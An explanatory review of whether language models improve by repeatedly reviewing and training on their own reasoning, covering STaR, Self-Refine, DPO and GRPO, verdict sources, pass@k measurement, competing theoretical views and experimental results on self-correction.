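# Whether language models reason better after repeatedly reviewing their own work, and whether the gains carry to new domains

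## What self-review is and how its effects are measured

In self-review, a large language model judges, criticises or revises its own reasoning. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine, so it can write ten different solutions to the same mathematics problem, some right and some wrong. Researchers can use the model's review just to return the better answer. They can also train the model on the solutions it approved, have the trained model attempt the problems again, and repeat this for several rounds.

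Self-review is attractive largely because it could make training cheaper. Training a model to reason has depended on people who write worked solutions or at least supply the right answers, and experts who can do this are scarce. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a technical overview by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), adds that human feedback becomes less informative as a model approaches the level of the experts who give it. A model that could correct itself would escape both limits. Experiments on whether models can do this are hard to compare without knowing who or what judged the model's work and which problems the researchers tested it on afterwards.

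### The loop

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately minimal version of the loop, starting with a model and a set of problems without answers. One round goes as follows.

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem (eight, in their default setting).
2. The same model receives each solution back under different instructions: examine the reasoning as a critic, look for contradictions and missed cases, and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. It does this 16 times per solution, since any single verdict is noisy.
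3. Optionally, the model receives its own criticism and rewrites the solution, which then goes back for review, for up to four turns.
4. A rule converts the verdicts into training data. A solution with at least 60% favourable verdicts counts as good, one with at most 40% counts as bad, and anything in between drops out.
5. Training adjusts the parameters so that solutions like the good ones become more probable.
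6. The updated model returns to step 1.

Qi and colleagues ran two or three rounds on the same problems, and in another variant they moved from easy to harder problems between rounds. Rounds can be much shorter in reinforcement learning, where the model typically writes new solutions after every small update. A single training run may therefore contain thousands of rounds, each covering a few dozen problems.

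### From STaR to the reasoning models

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) believed their method, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), was the first by which a pretrained language model repeatedly improves itself with its own text. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a few examples of worked reasoning and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on it, and used the resulting model to generate the next training set. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

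The loop stalls on hard questions because a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step called rationalization. For each failed question, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reached that answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the question unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 72.5% with this step and 68.8% without it. The difference was small on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (10.7% against 10.1%).

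Rationalization trains a model to justify a conclusion that is already fixed. The filter checks only the final answer, and a guess on a five-way multiple-choice question is right about one time in five, so some training examples will be flawed positives, which pair a correct answer with bad reasoning.

A year later, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used review without any training. A model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, for at most four turns, with earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code, the final versions scored about 20 percentage points higher than the first drafts on average, though they barely improved on mathematics. Because the model's parameters never change, this kind of review can improve an answer, but carrying the improvement over to other problems requires training.

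In 2025 the emphasis moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format, but none for the reasoning in between. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to review its work while answering, re-examining steps and trying other approaches, although nobody had directly trained it to do so. This is strong evidence for reinforcement learning with known answers, but it does not show that a model can improve using only its own judgments, because an external check, either a reference answer or a set of program tests, decided whether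 each solution counted as correct.

Current methods involve much more than judging solutions. For example, a model can help choose which web pages to train on, or learn from the results of running code. Yang and colleagues divide the methods into acquiring data, selecting data, optimising the model, refining answers during use, and evaluating the model automatically throughout. In their scheme, the verdicts in Qi and colleagues' loop fall under selecting data, and Self-Refine falls under refining answers during use.

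### Where the verdict comes from

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to obtain a reward without human labels. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that R1-Zero underwent. Including the older practice of checking against a known answer, there are four options.

| Source of the verdict | What happens | Closed loop? |
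|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The model reads a solution and labels it correct or incorrect | Yes |
| A vote among samples | The most frequent final answer stands in for the truth | Yes |
| The model's confidence | Solutions to which the model gave higher probability earn more | Yes |
| An external check | A reference answer, a program run or a proof checker decides | No |

A majority-vote reward is 1 for a solution that ends in the most frequent answer among the sampled solutions and 0 for any other. Zelikman and colleagues had already suggested such a vote for running their loop on questions without known answers. It requires final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical problems much better than proofs. A reward based on the model's confidence doesn't require comparing answers. One version is the average log-probability of the tokens in the solution, which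 the model computes anyway as it writes.

In a closed loop, every verdict, label and correction comes from the model being trained. Papers define the term differently. Yang and colleagues call a loop closed even if it includes a separate teacher model or a verifier, as long as no human has to intervene. Qi and colleagues allow only the model and unlabelled problems. The stricter sense is more useful here because a compiler or an answer key adds information that the model may not have had, and a gain could then come from that information rather than from self-review.

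The word "external" causes similar confusion. He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward because checking can be much easier than solving. In their example, the model must search for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, but checking a proposed combination takes only arithmetic. This is a good reason to expect the model to judge such answers reliably, but a loop that relies on the model's own verdicts is still closed, however accurate they are.

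People still have some influence in the strict version. Qi and colleagues wrote the reviewer's instructions and compared several wordings against labels from a stronger model that had the reference answers.

### How a verdict changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning, which the STaR loop uses, is the simplest method. It trains the model to reproduce the approved solutions token by token and discards the rejected ones.

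Preference training uses the rejected solutions as well. Its data are pairs, a preferred solution w and a rejected solution l for the same problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Qi and colleagues, minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(w) / P₀(w)) − log(P(l) / P₀(l)) ] )

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a solution, P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of w's probability to l's rises above its value under the frozen copy. It can therefore fall while both solutions become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected solution, l, shrinks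 by a larger factor. The formula does not depend on whether w is correct.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a form of reinforcement learning and works from a reward for each solution. The established method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect on a given problem. GRPO drops that network and compares each solution with others that the model wrote for the same problem:

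advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy keep the process stable. If all the solutions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the problem affects the model only through that penalty. This happens with problems that are too easy or too hard.

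### One puzzle through one round

Qi and colleagues ran their main experiments on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The task is to work out who is which from what they say. The puzzles suit this research because each has exactly one solution, which a program can check, and because adding people makes them harder. With n people, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of knights and knaves. Before any self-training, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, solved 62.0% of puzzles with two or three people, 31.0% with four or five, and 10.3% with six to eight.

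In a puzzle with three people, Anna says that Ben is a knave. Ben says that Anna and Clara are of the same kind. Clara says that Ben is a knight.

Suppose Ben is a knight. Then Clara tells the truth and is a knight, while Anna lies and is a knave. But then Anna and Clara differ, so Ben's statement is false, which is impossible for a knight. Ben and Clara are therefore knaves, and Anna is a knight.

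In this example, a model writes eight solutions and reviews each one 16 times. The numbers below are made up, but the thresholds come from Qi and colleagues.

| Solution | Final answer | Favourable verdicts (of 16) | Label | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Anna is a knight | 13 | good | right |
| 2 | Only Anna is a knight | 8 | dropped | right |
| 3 | Only Anna is a knight | 5 | bad | right |
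| 4 | All three are knights | 10 | good | wrong |
| 5 | All three are knights | 6 | bad | wrong |
| 6 | All three are knights | 4 | bad | wrong |
| 7 | All three are knights | 3 | bad | wrong |
| 8 | Only Ben is a knight | 1 | bad | wrong |

Solutions 4 to 7 assume that Ben is honest, conclude that Clara is too, and never go back to Anna's statement. The reviewer misses this in solution 4 and also rejects a sound argument in solution 3.

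If each solution the reviewer judges good is paired with each one it judges bad, the round yields ten pairs for DPO. Four pairs prefer a right solution to a wrong one, and one prefers a wrong solution to a right one. In the other five, both solutions are right or both are wrong, so the preference gives no information about correctness. If each appearance in a pair counts as one push up or down, the right solutions receive five pushes up and two down, while the wrong ones receive five up and eight down, so the net effect still favors right solutions. A reviewer that makes many mistakes can therefore still be useful if it approves right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

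With the optional revision step, the reviewer might return solution 6 with the criticism that Anna cannot be a knight if her claim about Ben is false. The model rewrites the solution and reaches the right answer, and the reviewer approves it. The rejected draft and the approved rewrite form another pair.

In this example, changing only the source of the verdict would push the model in opposite directions. Suppose the researchers use GRPO with a majority vote. "All three are knights" wins with four votes out of eight. Its four solutions receive an advantage of +1, and the other four, including all three that are right, receive −1. With a reference answer, the three right solutions would receive about +1.3 and the five wrong ones about −0.8.

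In the next round, after the update, the model writes solutions to other puzzles and reviews them. The training has changed both its writing and its reviewing, because both use the same parameters.

### Measuring the result

The most common measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct. It corresponds to what a user gets by asking once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

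The two can move quite differently. Imagine a test of ten puzzles before and after a round of training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five puzzles: chance per sample | 50% | 80% |
| Three puzzles: chance per sample | 20% | 10% |
| Two puzzles: chance per sample | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 over the ten | 31% | 43% |
| pass@32 over the ten | 80% | 79% |

The model has become much more reliable on puzzles it could already solve half the time, slightly worse on three others, and no better on the two it could never solve. A user would notice the improvement, but anyone who drew 32 samples and picked out a correct one could have solved the same eight puzzles before the training. If training had instead raised the success rate on one of the two unsolved puzzles from 0% to 10% and changed nothing else, pass@1 would have risen from 31% to 32%, and pass@32 from 80% to 90%. Researchers who want to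 know whether training made new problems solvable therefore look at pass@k, since pass@1 alone can't settle the question.

Guesswork inflates pass@k, however. He et al. point out that with enough samples it approaches 100% on multiple-choice questions. The same happens on small Knights and Knaves puzzles. Three people allow eight combinations, so 32 random guesses include the right one about 99% of the time, and a high pass@32 is almost no evidence of reasoning. With eight people there are 256 combinations, and 32 random guesses include the right one about 12% of the time.

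The choice of test problems matters as much as the choice of measure. Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on new puzzles with two to eight. A better score on unseen puzzles with two or three people is the plainest kind of in-domain gain. A better score with four to eight people shows that the model can apply what it learned to harder problems with the same rules and answer format. Their overall accuracy averages across all seven sizes, two of which match the training set, so readers need the breakdown by size to separate the two results.

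Transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of problem that were not part of the training, needs a separate test. Qi and colleagues trained on OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs, and tested on several mathematics benchmarks and on Knights and Knaves. The mathematics tests are fairly close to the training material and the logic puzzles are further away, so the same training run can raise scores on one but not the other. Scores in a new domain can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. Work cited by He and colleagues traces early gains from confidence rewards to the model learning the correct output format, and a marking program gives credit for an answer in the right place whether or not the reasoning behind it has improved.

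## Three views of what repeated self-review can achieve

Researchers disagree about what repeated self-review can achieve, even when they agree on how to measure progress. Some think a model can keep improving by reviewing its own work, with each round starting from a higher level than the last. Others think self-review can only sharpen abilities the model already has, because it adds no information about which answers are correct. Still others think gains last only if the review relies on something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a collection of documents. Several researchers hold two of these views at once.

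### The climbing view

The climbing view rests on the premise that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but multiplying 89 by 97 takes a moment. Yang and colleagues treat this premise as the theoretical foundation of self-refinement. How far it holds depends on the task. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking a sum is about as hard as working it out, while testing a program is often much easier than writing it.

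The next premise is that even an error-prone reviewer can help, as in the puzzle example. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, write that the verifier "need not be perfect", as long as the solutions it accepts make better training data than unfiltered ones. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a fraction p of the model's solutions is right, and the reviewer approves right solutions at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Then:

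odds that an approved solution is right = p / (1 − p) × a / b

If 30% of a model's solutions are right and the reviewer approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, then 46% of the approved solutions are right. If training on those approved solutions made 46% of the model's new solutions right, and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, 63% of the approved solutions would be right after a second round and 77% after a third.

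Lee and Liang try to increase the ratio a/b by having the model review each solution in three ways. The model reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the real one, then checks facts and logic, then judges whether the solution is correct. It repeats each check up to five times and rejects any solution that fails once. If a right solution passed each check 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, and the results were independent, about 46% of right solutions would pass all fifteen checks, compared with 0.5% of wrong ones. Strict review rejects many right solutions, so the model has to attempt each problem more times.

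The last premise is that the process can be repeated. Training builds the benefit of the review into the model's parameters, so the next round begins with a better writer and perhaps a better reviewer. Lee and Liang's procedure stops after one round, so it supports the earlier premises more directly than this one. Chen and colleagues argue for continuing. They give the model only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and train it in two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver receives a majority-vote reward. The proposer is rewarded when some but not all of the solver's answers agree, which favours problems of moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems, so the supply of useful ones need not run out. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could let models "drive their own intellectual development in a closed-loop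 fashion".

For programming, the proposer also writes tests, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. This version is not fully closed because, although the model chooses the expected outputs, running the program shows what the code does.

### The sharpening view

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) begins with the objection that self-improvement cannot create information the model does not already contain. The objection is based on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone computes Z from Y, with no other access to X, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Here X is the set of correct answers, Y is the model before self-training, and Z is the model afterwards. The only outside input is a set of problems without answers.

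Any improvement must then come from what Huang and colleagues call "hidden knowledge", which the model contains but rarely expresses. One reason knowledge can stay hidden is that a model writes one token at a time. For example, a model might start with method A 60% of the time and then choose evenly among ten solutions, so that each has an overall probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it starts with method B, and nine times out of ten it then writes the same solution, which has an overall probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it will choose A and end up with a 6% solution, even though its most probable solution begins with B.

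Computing the probability of a finished solution is easy, but finding the most probable solution is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method stays fast as solutions get longer. A researcher can instead draw many samples, keep the one the model rates highest, and train the model on it, so that the model later produces it without the search. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, which may be their probability or the model's own judgement of them. They accept that checking is easier than producing and regard sharpening as a real improvement, but they differ from the climbing view on what the loop can reach.

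The view becomes more pessimistic if the response a model rates highest may be wrong. He et al. argue that rewards based on votes or confidence amplify the answers a model is already most likely to give, and they prove, under stated assumptions, that majority-vote training converges on the initial majority answer. In the puzzle with Anna, Ben and Clara, that answer was wrong. Whether sharpening helps then depends on how well the model's confidence matched correctness before training, and extra rounds cannot fix a poor match.

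The information argument is weaker than it looks. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from a theorem beyond what the axioms already contain, yet mathematicians learn a great deal by deriving theorems. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and argue that computation alone can increase it. Their examples include AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of board games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

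This gives supporters of the climbing view a reply to the objection that a closed loop has nothing to learn from. A model may contain an answer only in the way that axioms contain their theorems, and working it out would then be real progress. AlphaZero is a poor precedent for a model judging its own work, however, because the rules of the game determined who won. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also uses epiplexity, but adds that self-play keeps working only while the data it generates gives the model more to learn. Neither argument solves the problem of a model that is confident and wrong, which is the stronger part of the case for sharpening.

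### The grounding view

The grounding view starts from that problem. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) considers a student model whose outputs a verifier accepts or rejects, and defines the verifier's blind-spot rate as the share of the student's real errors that the verifier accepts. The training signal depends only on the verdicts, so repeated training removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the rest. The same argument applies when a model is its own verifier.

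Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, 50% contain errors that its reviewer always catches, and 20% contain errors that it never catches. After filtering, 60% of the training data is right and 40% is wrong. The next round changes nothing, and neither does asking the reviewer fifteen times, because it approves everything that is left. The earlier calculation, in which accuracy rose from round to round, assumed that every wrong solution had the same chance of rejection each time. Much of the disagreement between the views is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

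An external check can catch errors that the model overlooks, and it doesn't change when the model does. He and colleagues stress this stability in their closing argument. A compiler checks programs just as well when the model starts writing more sophisticated ones. The same is true of the proof checker for Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. By contrast, a reward based on the model's own confidence shifts with every update. External checks also take little compute and need no human labels, so researchers can apply them to as many solutions as they can generate.

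The other way to ground the loop is to use material from outside the model. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why self-play stalls without it. When a model trains on questions and answers it invented, factual errors accumulate. And because the model plays both questioner and answerer, both roles have the same knowledge, so the questioner has difficulty posing a real challenge. They therefore let only the questioner read documents from a large collection.

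*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its documents from the open web instead, because ready-made collections often cover specialised fields poorly. The method starts with the name of a field, such as physics.

1. The model divides the field into narrower and narrower topics, and a program compares the names of the broader ones with Wikipedia titles to weed out invented concepts.
2. The system searches the web for pages on one of the narrowest topics and removes advertisements, menus and duplicate text.
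3. In the role of challenger, the model reads a page and writes questions with reference answers.
4. In the role of solver, the same model answers without seeing the page, and a program compares its answers with the reference.
5. Both roles learn from the result. The challenger earns most for questions that the solver gets right about half the time, and the search shifts towards topics that yield such questions.

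A web page is a much less reliable source of grounding than a proof checker, because the page may be wrong or the model may misread it when writing the reference answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best where a program can reliably check correctness, as in mathematics, and that law and medicine are harder because several answers may be acceptable. The case for grounding is therefore strongest in fields that already have good checks.

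Few researchers belong to only one camp. He and colleagues take the sharpening view of votes and confidence, and the grounding view of what will work in the long run. They also rely on the climbing view's main premise when they class self-verification as external. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) combines the views in sequence. A closed loop runs until it yields nothing more that can be learned, and training then continues on outside samples. Chen and colleagues are optimistic, but concede that a model that keeps agreeing with itself on a wrong answer cannot be corrected without external guidance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further and argues that independent verification is what makes repeated self-training cumulative.

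### Five questions on which they part

The three views lead to different predictions on five questions. Their proponents do not address all five, so some of these predictions are inferred from the views' premises rather than stated by any proponent.

| Question | Climbing | Sharpening | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is self-judgement good enough? | Yes, wherever checking is clearly easier than solving | Only where the model's confidence already matches correctness | At first, but undetected errors limit how far it can go |
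| Do further rounds add ability? | Yes, later models solve problems the first could not | No, they make existing answers more frequent, and may end in collapse | Only if checks or material keep coming from outside |
| What does the number of problems do? | More and more varied problems give the model more to learn from | More problems without answers add no information about correctness | More problems help if they bring checkable answers or new material |
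| Do gains transfer? | Yes, to the extent that the model learns general habits of reasoning | Only to domains where the model's preferred answers tend to be right | Yes, across the fields that the outside material covers |
| Does review reward sound or merely plausible reasoning? | Mostly sound, because flaws are easier to spot than to avoid | Whatever the model already finds convincing | Merely plausible, unless the check reaches the reasoning itself |

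On the question of ability, a score that rises for several rounds is compatible with every view. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) proposes a sharper test. Under this test, gains count as amplification if they do not accelerate and the trained model stays below what the original could reach with a large number of samples. They count as compounding if they accelerate from round to round or the trained model passes that level. Compounding would be good evidence for climbing, but it would not quite refute sharpening. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 256 samples will include a correct solution only about 2.5% of the time, so the problem will usually look unsolvable. Huang and colleagues show in theory that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can reach responses that the original model would hardly ever produce, and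 they still call this sharpening.

The prediction about the number of problems is also open to challenge because it treats each problem separately. Learning from one problem affects how a model answers others through shared parameters, an effect that *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models mathematically. This effect could spread mistakes as easily as skill.

Gains in a new domain would not settle the matter either, because training that makes a model more decisive could raise its scores there if the answers it already tended to give were right. The choice of material matters more for the grounding view. Liu and colleagues expect a varied collection of documents to improve reasoning broadly, while Li and colleagues aim the training at a chosen field.

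An external check can catch unsound reasoning only if it examines the reasoning. Comparing final answers with a reference lets through solutions that reach the right answer by flawed steps, while a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof. In a closed loop, the reviewer can check the steps, which an answer key does not allow, but the reviewer may share the writer's misconceptions. Lee and Liang themselves warn that training on self-approved solutions could make a model more confident in flawed patterns of reasoning.

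## Whether a model can judge its own reasoning well enough to improve it

A model that reviews its own reasoning can either rewrite the answers it judges wrong or write several answers and keep the ones it judges right. Rewriting requires more accurate judgement, because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### When rewriting pays

Suppose a model answers a share a of its problems correctly, then reviews and rewrites its work. The review repairs a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share w of the right ones. Then:

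new accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy rises only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that (1 − a)c must be larger than aw. Rearranged, the condition is:

c / w > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 1 when half the answers are correct, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. A strong model therefore needs a much more careful reviewer than a weak one, because it has more correct answers that review could make wrong.

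Suppose each round of review corrects a share c = 10% of a model's wrong answers and spoils a share w = 5% of its right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 points and loses 2.5, so it rises to 52.5%. A model that starts at 80% gains 2 points and loses 4, so it falls to 78%. If the rates stayed the same in every round, both models would approach c/(c + w), which is 67% here. After ten rounds they would be at about 63% and 69%.

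In practice, the rates change between rounds, because easy errors tend to get corrected first and training between rounds alters both the writer and the reviewer. The 67% figure assumes one fixed pair of rates, so a real loop may reach a different figure.

Each rate also has two parts. The model repairs a wrong answer by noticing the error and then fixing it, and spoils a right one by raising a false alarm and then writing something worse. Suppose a model objects to half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. It would produce the rates in the example if, among the answers it objected to, it fixed a fifth of the wrong ones and spoiled half of the right ones. A model that approves every answer changes nothing, so c and w are both zero.

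Choosing among answers demands less of the reviewer. Rejecting a right answer removes it from the pool but doesn't turn it into a wrong one. As in the puzzle example, the reviewer only has to approve right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, however accurate the model already is.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this kind of selection gains. For a writer f and a reviewer g, they define the generation-verification gap as

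gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

J is the average score, usually accuracy. The term f_g stands for the writer's output after the reviewer has reweighted it:

f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × weight(g's score for y)

Here x is a problem and y is a solution. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for solutions that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the gap is the accuracy of the approved solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. In self-review, f and g are the same model. In the earlier example, where filtering raised the share of correct solutions from 30% to 46%, the gap is 16 percentage points.

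A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each problem by the room for improvement, then average over the problems. For example, if a model starts at 30% accuracy on a problem and gains 16 points, it has gained 16 of a possible 70 points, or 23%.

The gap measures only the contribution of the model's verdicts, while a comparison of scores before and after training also includes other effects. After one round of self-training on GSM8K, two of the Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, improved by more than the gap could explain. The extra gain came from putting answers in the required format.

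The main experiments drew 128 solutions to each problem and had the model judge each one once. On mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The smallest models and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or below with nearly every form of review. With the most reliable forms of review, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

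The kind of problem mattered as much as the size of the model. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right 8.8% of the time and had a gap of 17 points, so selection roughly tripled its accuracy. The three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps within a tenth of a point of zero. Checking a finished Sudoku only requires reading along the rows, columns and boxes, so it is easier than solving one, as the climbing view assumes, but most of the models couldn't take advantage of this.

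On factual questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, although the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. This makes sense because a model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against.

Song and colleagues also found that, with a fixed reviewer, the gap shrank as the writer became more capable, presumably because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. When they trained Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes on solutions the models themselves had approved, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for all four. Combining three forms of review helped a little. When Qwen-2 72B reviewed its own solutions, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single form and 3.7 when a solution had to pass all three.

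### The negative results of 2023

Self-Refine had produced almost no gain on mathematics, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that rewriting often made reasoning worse. In its experiments, OpenAI's models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model decided whether to change its answer. In another, a program compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the process as soon as the model was right.

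| Model and test | First answer | Model decides, two rounds | Reference decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Several earlier papers had reported gains using the stopping rule in the last column. The rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so w is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the reviewer. Even random guessing could therefore be mistaken for self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options, which leaves four after a wrong first answer. Two different random guesses among those four would find the right answer half the time, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with "self-correction".

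Without the reference answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to abandon a right one than to fix a wrong one. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the same test. Huang, Chen and colleagues also tried other review instructions, and none raised accuracy. The best of them lowered GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score by only half a point, or one question out of the 200 they used.

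Comparing methods that used different numbers of model responses also inflated the reported gains. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 83.0% with a debate that used nine responses, but a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

Weak instructions for the first draft also inflated the gains from revision. One task in Self-Refine is to write text that includes a long list of given words. In the original experiment, revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the instructions for giving feedback described the task more fully than those for the first draft. When Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for the first draft, it scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's revision then lowered the score to 75.1%.

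In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find mistakes and whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. People marked the first mistake in each solution, if there was one, except in one task where a program did most of the marking. Five models then had to name the step with the first mistake, or report that there was none.

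GPT-4 was best at finding the mistakes, with a score of 52.9%. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, scored at most 24.7%. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not obscure. Having the models examine every step and write out their reasons didn't solve the problem. It led to more false alarms on solutions without mistakes, probably because each extra check is another chance to raise one.

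When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was, its accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few answers that had been right became wrong. A model given the location also knows that there is a mistake, so it doesn't have to search for one and avoids most false alarms. The model's weakness was therefore in noticing mistakes. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a large model that was simply asked to find them, which suggested that training could help.

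### Newer models that only receive new instructions

Revision can still make more capable models less accurate. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine on four more recent models and five tasks in *Beyond Output Critique*. After one revision, average accuracy fell for three of the four models, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 69% to 61%.

Wan et al.'s own method, Self-Thought, involves no training, reference answers or external verifier. After a first attempt, the model writes an abstract description of the problem, with its variables, its constraints and a general strategy. Wan et al. call this step task abstraction. The model then solves the problem again using this description.

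They report how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled, so we can check the condition on c/w directly. The table shows this check for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

| Model and method | Accuracy before and after | c | w | c/w | c/w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Refine | 38.8% → 25.5% | 18% | 63% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
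| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Thought | 38.8% → 87.8% | 83% | 5% | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Refine | 84.7% → 52.0% | 33% | 45% | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought | 84.7% → 85.7% | 80% | 13% | 6.0 | 5.5 |

With Self-Thought, DeepSeek-R1 corrected four out of five of its wrong answers, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. It also changed 13% of its right answers to wrong ones, and because it had started with far more right answers than wrong, these new errors cancelled nearly all the corrections.

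Self-Thought raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on the five tasks from 30% to 54% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 51%. Models trained to reason at length gained much less, with o3-mini rising from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%.

Self-review may not explain much of this improvement. Self-Thought doesn't require the model to find a flaw in its draft. The description of the problem works as a better set of instructions, which Huang, Chen and colleagues had warned about. For example, GPT-4o-mini went from 55% to 100% at sorting words, but a clear procedure may be all the model needs for that task. Giving the model the description before its first attempt would show whether the draft contributes anything. Wan and colleagues also pass descriptions written by large models to smaller ones, but then the help comes from outside the small model.

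### Training a model to revise

Since 2024, researchers have had more success with reinforcement learning, but the successful methods rely on reference answers during training. The trained models then revise their solutions to new problems without reference answers, so they do review their own work in use, although they did not learn to do so from their own judgment alone.

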